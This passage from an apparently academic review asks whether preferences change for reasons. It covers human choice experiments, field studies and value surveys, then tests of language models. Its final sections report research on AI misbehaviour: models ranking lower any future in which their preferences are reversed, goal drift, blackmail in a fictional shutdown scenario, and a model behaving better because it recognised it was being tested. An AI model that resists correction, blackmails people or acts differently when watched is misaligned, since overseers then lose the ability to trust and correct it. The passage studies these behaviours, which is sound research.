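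The statistician Leonard Savage defended the principle, but he made the pair of choices it forbids when Allais put a problem like this to him. After thinking about it, he reversed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Someone who gives up a certain million and then draws ticket 1 will regret it for the rest of her life, whereas someone who picks D and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway.

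In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 students a problem of this kind, showed them a written argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Few were persuaded by the argument for Savage's side, and violating the principle remained the most common response. The sample was tiny and the money was hypothetical, but according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), two much larger recent experiments found the same thing.

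### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got more encouraging results by asking people about the rules first. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between bets for real money. Whenever a choice broke a rule they had accepted, the experimenters showed them the choice and the rule together and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

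About 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A", to check that participants were not just agreeing with everything. Only about 10 per cent accepted those. But accepting a rule did not help people to follow it. They broke a rule 30 per cent of the time when they had accepted it and 24 per cent of the time when they had not, which is not a significant difference.

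| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way whenever the same pair comes up | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you choose A from A, B and C, choose it from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore the particular outcome that two bets share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
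| Choose the bet with the better chance of reaching any given sum | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

The overall figure averages over a lot of variation, and some of these people may just have been following a rule because it was given to them. Those who had accepted one of the silly opposite rules changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule and to fit its opposite 31 per cent of the time each. Among participants who did badly on a test of careful thinking, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent dropped it. Those who did well were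 about equally likely to do either. One would not expect this if careful thought generally led people to accept the axiom.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data and found that people changed choices that broke a rule reliably more often than choices that broke its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the rule about A, B and C. For some of the others, there was too little evidence to tell. For example, people changed 79 per cent of the choices that broke the simplest rule, to choose the same way each time, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite for comparison. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about A, B and C on 451 new people online. On average, participants who had broken the rule corrected 21 per cent of their violations, and those who had broken its opposite corrected 7 per cent. The effect therefore held for this rule, but it was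 much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the same measure gave 71 and 17 per cent.

### Seeing two answers side by side

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students imaginary choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same choice in several ways, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same chances. When a student's answers differed, they showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently, without asking her to accept a rule. They also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed.

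The 237 students who came back for a second session changed inconsistent answers to consistent ones 46 per cent of the time, but made consistent answers inconsistent only 1.9 per cent of the time. So they were not changing answers merely because someone had asked about them. Some may still have felt that an experimenter who pointed out a conflict wanted them to resolve it. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible.

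Circular preferences fell even more steeply, from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of those possible. Before making any choices, just over half of these students had said that they could imagine having such preferences. Yet when the experimenters pointed out a circle and offered to let them rank the options, they usually ranked them. The improvement did not carry over well to new choices. Students had an average of 1.1 circles at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, but 0.8 when they returned two to four weeks later and faced choices that mostly involved different sums of money.

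The result most relevant to the student who moved from medicine to physics is how people explained their revisions. In 45.7 per cent of cases they said they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38.4 per cent they said answering the questions had made them "change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, it could equally mean that the students formed new preferences by thinking. One way to investigate this is to see whether people make the same choices twice. Choices from the two sessions agreed 68.1 per cent of the time before reconsideration and 72.2 per cent afterwards. This small increase suggests slightly more stable preferences, but a student who built her preference afresh each time from the same materials might also arrive at the same answer.

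### When people have a reason to be inconsistent

One kind of inconsistency among the Cornell students did not decline. Some chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe alternative, and they did this about as often at the end of the experiment as at the beginning. Perhaps they thought the earlier choice was relevant, as Allais thought the lost million was.

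Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, deliberately used bets that give people a reason to break the rules. One pair looks like this, with the chance of each outcome at the top:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second bet | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first bet gives a 62 per cent chance of at least €9, against 58 per cent for the second, and both give a 20 per cent chance of €30. Everyone should therefore take the first, according to the last rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's list. But someone who takes it may get nothing, if the outcome is the one in the last column, and know that the other bet would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller sums, 42 per cent of 90 people took the second bet.

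Herweg and colleagues also left out the silly opposite rules, which they thought made the sensible ones look better than they were, and let people revisit all their choices. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and finally endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and finally rejected the rule. About 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for three of the four rules they tested, all except the rule that favours the first bet above.

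Together, these experiments suggest that people tend to correct an inconsistency when they see no reason for it and keep it when they see one. Nobody has a reason to prefer one investment when it is drawn as a two-stage gamble and another when it is drawn as a single one. Fear of regret may be a reason, but counting revisions cannot settle whether it is a good one, because people become coherent whether they change their choices or drop the rule.

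In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats an expected-utility analysis as only an argument, one that compares a person's decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. In his view, the comparison is good for someone who will make many small bets and can expect her luck to even out. It is less obviously good for someone who will be offered a guaranteed million dollars once, or for a student who will choose a career once and has to work out what the possible outcomes are worth to her while she is choosing.

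## Field studies and surveys of how lasting reasoned changes are

Most people in these experiments changed their minds within an hour or two, while an experimenter watched. The student who comes to prefer physics has to keep preferring it through a bad exam, a dull term and the company of friends who chose differently. To test whether preferences last under such conditions, researchers can give people reasons in ordinary settings and check on them later, or follow people for years without intervening.

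### A class on eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. One group read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant. The other group did the same with an article on giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

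The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The effect lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading. Only one student seemed to have become a vegetarian, so the fall came from many students buying slightly less meat.

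The receipts matter because people's stated plans can be a poor guide to what they eat. In *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) ran three randomised experiments with a twenty-minute film and found that even very large changes in intention did not change behaviour.

The Riverside experiment had weaknesses. The researchers could assign students almost at random in the spring but had less control in the autumn. They also sent everyone a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In each group, only 10 per cent of the students who used it bought a meal without meat. Students' opinions barely predicted their purchases, with a correlation of −0.13. If the argument had worked by convincing students, one would expect those who accepted it to buy much less meat than those who did not.

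The researchers disagreed about what had caused the change. All the assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and more than half the students had watched at least part of an optional film with footage from factory farms. According to Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom*, Schwitzgebel thought rational argument had probably contributed least, while Cokelet and Singer thought it might have contributed more.

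*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) tested some of this. This time all 730 students studied the ethics of meat, about half of them watched the film in class, and most of the assistants were not vegetarians. The researchers compared the students' purchases with those of 226 others who were not taking the courses.

| Group | Thought factory-farmed meat unethical, before and after | Purchases containing meat, before and after |
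|---|---|---|
| Discussion and film | 35% and 51% | 30% and 21% |
| Discussion only | 37% and 56% | 30% and 25% |
| Students not on the courses | Not asked | 31% and 30% |

The harrowing film made no detectable difference to opinions, though it may have had some extra effect on meat purchases. Those purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian. So the change did not depend on the film or a vegetarian assistant. The evidence that purchases fell without the film is thin, because the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students, and the comparison group was not randomly assigned.

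Reading and discussion also involve more than argument. Students learned facts about farms and heard what their classmates thought. At the end of each class, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and 5 to 79 per cent did, depending on the class. One assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow purchases for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the restaurants. The longest follow-up comes from Occidental College in California, where Andrew Jalil and colleagues arranged for some economics classes to hear a talk on meat, climate change and health. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet* quotes their finding that the talk's effect weakened after the first semester but lasted the academic year, while Schwitzgebel and colleagues say it had almost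 disappeared by the end of that year. Jalil's team later examined more than 100,000 meals over three years and found that meat consumption fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal.

A short lesson can therefore affect what people choose for years, but this one need not have given anyone a new fundamental preference. Most students presumably disliked animal suffering and climate change already, and learning that their lunch contributed to them would change only a derived preference.

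### Conversations on the doorstep

Prejudice is a harder case, since many psychologists think that people acquire it in childhood and rarely lose it. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Miami who went door to door and talked with voters about transgender people for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters for their views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and invited them to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead. Broockman and Kalla then followed 501 voters from the two groups with surveys that appeared unrelated to the visits.

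The conversations made voters' feelings about transgender people about 10 points warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference between the groups was still there after three months. For comparison, Americans' feelings about gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Voters who had talked about transgender people also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, though this showed up only once the survey explained what "transgender" meant. Six weeks after the visits, the researchers showed both groups an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained, and by three months the advertisement's effect had worn off.

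The Miami conversations mixed argument, personal stories and contact with a friendly stranger. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, separated some of these in three further experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. When they also exchanged stories with voters without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. In the other two experiments, on transgender people, the effects were 0.08 and 0.04. An effect of 0.08 is very small. It means that a random voter who had exchanged stories would have a more favourable attitude than a random voter from the comparison group about 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the conversations did nothing.

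Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested different uses of stories separately and found the best support for "perspective-getting", in which voters hear about the experiences of someone from the other group. Asking voters to recall being judged themselves may therefore not have been what reduced prejudice.

Reasons may still have played a part. Most voters had probably heard the standard arguments about immigration many times, whereas the story was new to them. The experience of living in fear of deportation counts against deporting people, and Dietrich and List's policy maker was likewise unmoved by the idea of war until he heard someone describe one. But a voter might also have softened because the canvasser was pleasant and listened. Researchers could test this by later telling some voters that the story was untrue. Anyone who had taken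 it as a reason should then change their mind back, at least in part.

### A weekend of deliberation

In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The participants received balanced briefings, questioned experts, and discussed five areas of policy in groups of about thirteen. The event was a deliberative poll, in which researchers survey people before and after they have had a good opportunity to think about the issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) gives participants' average views on 26 of the most divisive proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

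| Area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Views on immigration moved more than a point over the weekend, but only about a third of a point remained by the following July. Compared with a control group of 844 people, the long-term effects on policy views seem to have disappeared. At a later event in the same series, on democratic reform, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30 to 48 per cent over the weekend but was down to 38 per cent three months later. Siu reports in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* that some changes of opinion persisted among young voters who deliberated in July 2024.

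People who reverted were not necessarily unreasonable. They may have forgotten the arguments or heard new ones during the presidential campaign, and an average score cannot show which.

The voting results are more puzzling. A year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group preferred him by only 4. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. On this account, the lasting effect was mainly a habit of paying attention rather than the conclusions people reached in Dallas.

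That may be right, but the 28-point lead is a poor measure of the weekend's effect because the two groups differed from the start. The control group was already about a third of a point more conservative, and the share of its members who had not gone beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found more support for Biden than they expected, mostly among people with moderate, slightly left-leaning views. But they estimated that the weekend's changes in policy views contributed only about 2 percentage points. They also could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending a weekend with a dozen strangers.

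Field experiments like these can test whether a change lasts in ordinary life, even when people hear attacks on it, which laboratory experiments rarely do. But researchers have less control over what people hear and whom they meet, so it is harder to tell whether a reason produced the change.

### Values over the years

Surveys can follow people for much longer, and some ask about things closer to fundamental preferences. Many use a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures how much people care about values such as security, tradition, achievement, pleasure and helping others. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. People who cared more than others about a value at the start mostly still did at the end. This result compares people with one another, so it would not reveal a change that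 affected everyone equally.

Distinguishing a lasting change from a passing one takes at least three interviews. Suppose someone rates the importance of tradition at 3 and then, two years later, at 5. Her next answer should be close to 5 if she has really changed her mind, but closer to 4 if she has a settled view of about 4 and her answers vary around it. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) applied this reasoning to 183 questions from a large American survey. Most of the changes they found looked like temporary shifts or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

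Anat Bardi and colleagues found in 2009 that people whose lives had changed more also tended to change their values more. When people came to care more about one value, such as achievement, they tended to care a little less about values that conflict with it. In 2018, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues reported that new mothers came to put more weight on security, tradition and conformity.

But people also choose their circumstances to suit their values. In 2014, Bardi and colleagues studied police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles moving to Britain. In every group, people's values already suited their new situation early on. Further adjustment was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed most. If physicists and doctors hold different values at forty, then, their careers may not be the cause, because they may already have differed at eighteen.

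Even when a survey records a change in the same person, it rarely shows that a reason produced the change. A new mother may care more about security because she has thought about how much her child depends on her, but the cause could also be exhaustion or a change in how her relatives treat her. Asking her would help a little, but the choice-blindness experiments showed how easily people give sincere reasons that played no part in a choice. Stable values are just as hard to interpret. A person might keep hers for thirty years because she often reconsiders them and finds them sound, or because she never thinks about them and changing would be a nuisance. Theorists give that nuisance as one argument for conservatism about preferences.

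Experiments can give better evidence of what causes values to change. In 2014, Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv gave students exercises designed to make them value helping others more, including one in which they had to persuade themselves that helping was important. The students came to value helping more than a control group did, and the change lasted at least four weeks. However, the exercises also included subtle reminders of helping that were meant to work without any reasoning, so the experiment does not show that reasons persuaded the students.

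### Whether people expect to change

In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, thirty-year-olds' predictions with forty-year-olds' memories. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion", because people seem to think they have just finished becoming who they will always be. In another part of the study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see now the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

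The gap could come from errors in people's memories rather than in their predictions. Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found in 2001 that people tend to remember their former selves as worse than they rated themselves at the time, so they overestimate how much they have improved. To address this, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a survey that had measured Americans' personalities twice, about ten years apart. The actual changes were closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted, but the comparison covered only personality, not values or tastes.

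Subtracting people's present ratings from their predicted ones can also understate how much change they expect. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 7, and in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 4 or 6. If she has to predict one number, 5 is a sensible guess. A researcher will then record that she expects no change, although she knows her rating will move by a point in one direction or the other. Quoidbach and colleagues partly met this objection by asking other people how much they had changed or would change, without asking in which direction, and found the same gap. Measurement error can also exaggerate actual change, because people who fill in the same questionnaire twice give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed.

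So people probably underestimate how much they will change, but it is unclear by how much, especially in their values. This matters for anyone using Pettigrew's weighted selves, because she has to put a number on what her later self will want. If the student assumes she will want much the same things at thirty-five, she will count her present preferences twice. She could make a better estimate from a survey that asked the same physics students at twenty and again at thirty-five what they cared about.

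## Tests of whether language models hold and revise preferences for reasons

A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones unless someone supplies it. Researchers can therefore give it the same choice hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. They could not do this with a person, who may remember her earlier answers.

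### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and required it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each option.

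They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If a set of such numbers also predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, a single noisy ranking describes the model well.

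Among the 23 models they tested, the larger ones were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose at random between each pair. The utilities also predicted answers to open-ended questions to some extent. When asked which painting in a museum they would save from a fire, for instance, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

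Newer models look similar on this kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. But the paper is about a gap between how models rank outcomes and what they do when those outcomes serve as incentives.

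The format of a question can also have a large effect on a model's choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Models from several families often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options, especially over periods of one to five years. Changing the labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y" usually had less effect.

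Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes this bias from the ranking but can disguise it, because a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between all alternatives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, that two labels for the same alternative should each get half of the probability. A model that fails this condition favors one of the labels, which could easily be mistaken for a preference between alternatives.

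### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) doubt that the remaining inconsistencies are just noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should hit.

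Suppose a model has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option. If it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that all seven models broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

This does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, and a model with a single ranking can break the rule if C is very noisy. But such a model cannot produce a true circle, and Chawla and colleagues found some. One model usually sacrificed a male athlete to spare a male executive, the executive to spare an old woman, and the old woman to spare the athlete.

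Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may use several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose that a model answers each question from one of these, picked at random:

- medicine ≻ law ≻ physics
- law ≻ physics ≻ medicine
- physics ≻ medicine ≻ law

Two of the three rankings put medicine above law, two put law above physics, and two put physics above medicine. If researchers ask about each pair many times, the model will make each of these three choices about two-thirds of the time. Its usual choices form a circle, although none of the rankings it uses is circular. Voters with consistent preferences can produce the same result in an election. Chawla and colleagues think models might pick up such a mixture of rankings from the millions of people who wrote their training text, but the researchers claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

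Some of their results make it hard to treat each extra ranking as a separate set of values. Cities have one correct order by population, yet describing the answers of OLMo 3 7B, a small model, took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, though the fitting method is less reliable with that many. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the moral dilemmas, but the jokes took about three. The extra rankings may reflect different kinds of error as well as different points of view. These results are compatible with the high accuracy of a single ranking, which can predict nine choices in ten even if its errors on the rest follow a pattern.

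### Giving reasons before and after a choice

A model could have a stable ranking without any reasons behind it, so researchers also need to test whether its choices respond to reasons. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three small models for choices about affordable housing in three ways: with no rationale, with a rationale after the choice, and with a rationale before it. The table shows how often the choices in each rationale condition matched those made without one.

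| Model | Choice first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

A rationale can influence a model's choice only if the model writes it first, because it then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the choice. Gemma's choices changed in about a third of cases when it wrote the rationale first. This resembles the poster experiment, in which students who wrote down their reasons chose different posters. The change in Gemma's choices does not show that the models responded to the merits of what they had written. To test that, researchers would need to compare the effects of good rationales with those of bad ones, or of irrelevant text of the same length.

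### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted an experiment in which people who agree to argue for a view they reject often move towards it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on a neutral topic. They then asked it to rate Putin as a leader, telling it to ignore the essay and give its true view.

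In their second study, with 900 conversations, they ordered the model to write a particular essay in half of the cases. In the other half, they said that it could freely choose which side to take but that one would be more useful to them. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free choice" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
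| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings moved towards the essay's position either way, and moved further when the prompt offered a choice. Lehr and colleagues had another model score the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the extra movement. They concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, but did not claim that it is conscious.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study but sometimes supplied the essay themselves, and the ratings still moved towards the essay's position. A model predicts its next words from everything in the conversation, whoever wrote it, so they saw no need to explain the shift by giving the model a self. This explains the basic shift well, but they did not repeat the comparison between ordering the model to write the essay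 and letting it choose, which was the main evidence for Lehr and colleagues' conclusion. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they have new data against the criticism, and that they had only ever claimed the model mimics people.

Another experiment suggests that authorship can affect whether a model revises an answer. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to a different model, it changed its mind about as often whether it saw the answer (33.2 per cent) or not (31.3 per cent). Cummins and colleagues could reply that "this was your answer" is just more text, which can influence a prediction as any other text can.

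Either way, it is a poor example of a preference changing for a reason. The essays contained arguments, but GPT-4o presumably already had access to the arguments on both sides, and choosing to write an essay is not evidence about Putin. The change also lasts only as long as the conversation, because writing the essay does not alter the model itself.

### Reconsidering a goal and drifting from it

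In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen and colleagues worry about models that behave well only because they do not reflect. They suggest that a model working on a hard problem might step back to reconsider its priorities and change them. In one test, they give a model a problem involving several resources and ask which resource in each pair it would rather have. If its preferences are circular, they point this out and ask whether it wants to change them to remove the circle.

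This is close to what Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people, but it lacks their check for whether subjects are merely agreeing. Researchers could add one by asking models whether they would like to make a consistent set of preferences circular. It also matters whether a revision lasts, because a model can agree to change its preferences and then give the old answers in the next conversation.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models are willing to have their preferences changed. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently and had it also rank a future in which its preference between the two had reversed. Larger models tended to rank such futures lower when the reversal was more severe. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but the test measured only choices between hypothetical outcomes, and those choices could reflect the many stories in the models'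 training data about machines that resist having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues say the finding does not show that models resist such changes.

Later work has focused more on goals that change without the agent reconsidering them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues define goal drift in *Technical Report* (2025) as an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. They gave agents a goal, exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue another goal as a means to it, and measured how far their behaviour departed from a neutral baseline. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). All the agents drifted more when the task was long, required them to adapt and put them under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) continues this work on how contextual pressure can undermine an agent's goals.

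Arike and colleagues found signs that agents increasingly repeat patterns from earlier in the text as it gets longer. Like the student who changed her mind because she slept badly, an agent that drifts in this way has not found a reason to prefer something else. The researchers had also assigned the goal minutes or hours before, so its loss is weak evidence about any preferences the model got from training.

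### Training on behaviour and training on reasons

Training alters the model itself. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compared ways of training the company's model, Claude, to behave well in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model about to be decommissioned reads emails showing that the employee responsible is having an affair, and can blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong in 22 per cent of the paper's tests.

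The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing similar temptations and refusing them. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples with an added instruction, for instance to think carefully about honesty and the role of AI, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these examples also refused, but said more about why. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and the results were similar when every set had the same number of examples.

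In another set of examples, people asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, answered thoughtfully. With this set, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate to about 1 per cent using roughly a tenth as much text as in the first set, and the model also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. If Claude had only learned to refuse blackmail, training on advice to other people should not have helped so much.

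These results are the best evidence in this area that training on reasons does more than training on behaviour. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instructions also changed the tone and care of the answers. A further experiment could train a model on the same refusals with carefully written but terrible reasons. If the model behaved just as well afterwards, the quality of the reasons would not have mattered.

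There is also some evidence that the model learns to play a character. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, although a good reason not to sabotage cancer research applies whatever the AI is called. Even after training on documents about Claude's values, models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cautions more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

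People supply the reasons in this kind of training. Anthropic wrote a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and says in *Claude's new constitution* that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop. Claude contributed by rewriting the advice to fit the statement, and when Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. But Claude was given the relevant passage and told to follow it. The experiments therefore bear on whether reasons can shape preferences, and much less on whether an agent can construct its own.

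### Looking behind the answers

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where this was false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

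A model's written reasoning may leave out considerations that influence it, because models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

A behaviourist holds that a model's preferences are nothing more than a ranking that predicts its choices in enough settings, while a mentalist needs evidence of a state inside the model that produces those choices. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the model contains information about its utilities, but not that it uses the information to choose. Researchers could find out whether it does by altering that activity and seeing whether the choices change accordingly, as they did with Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.
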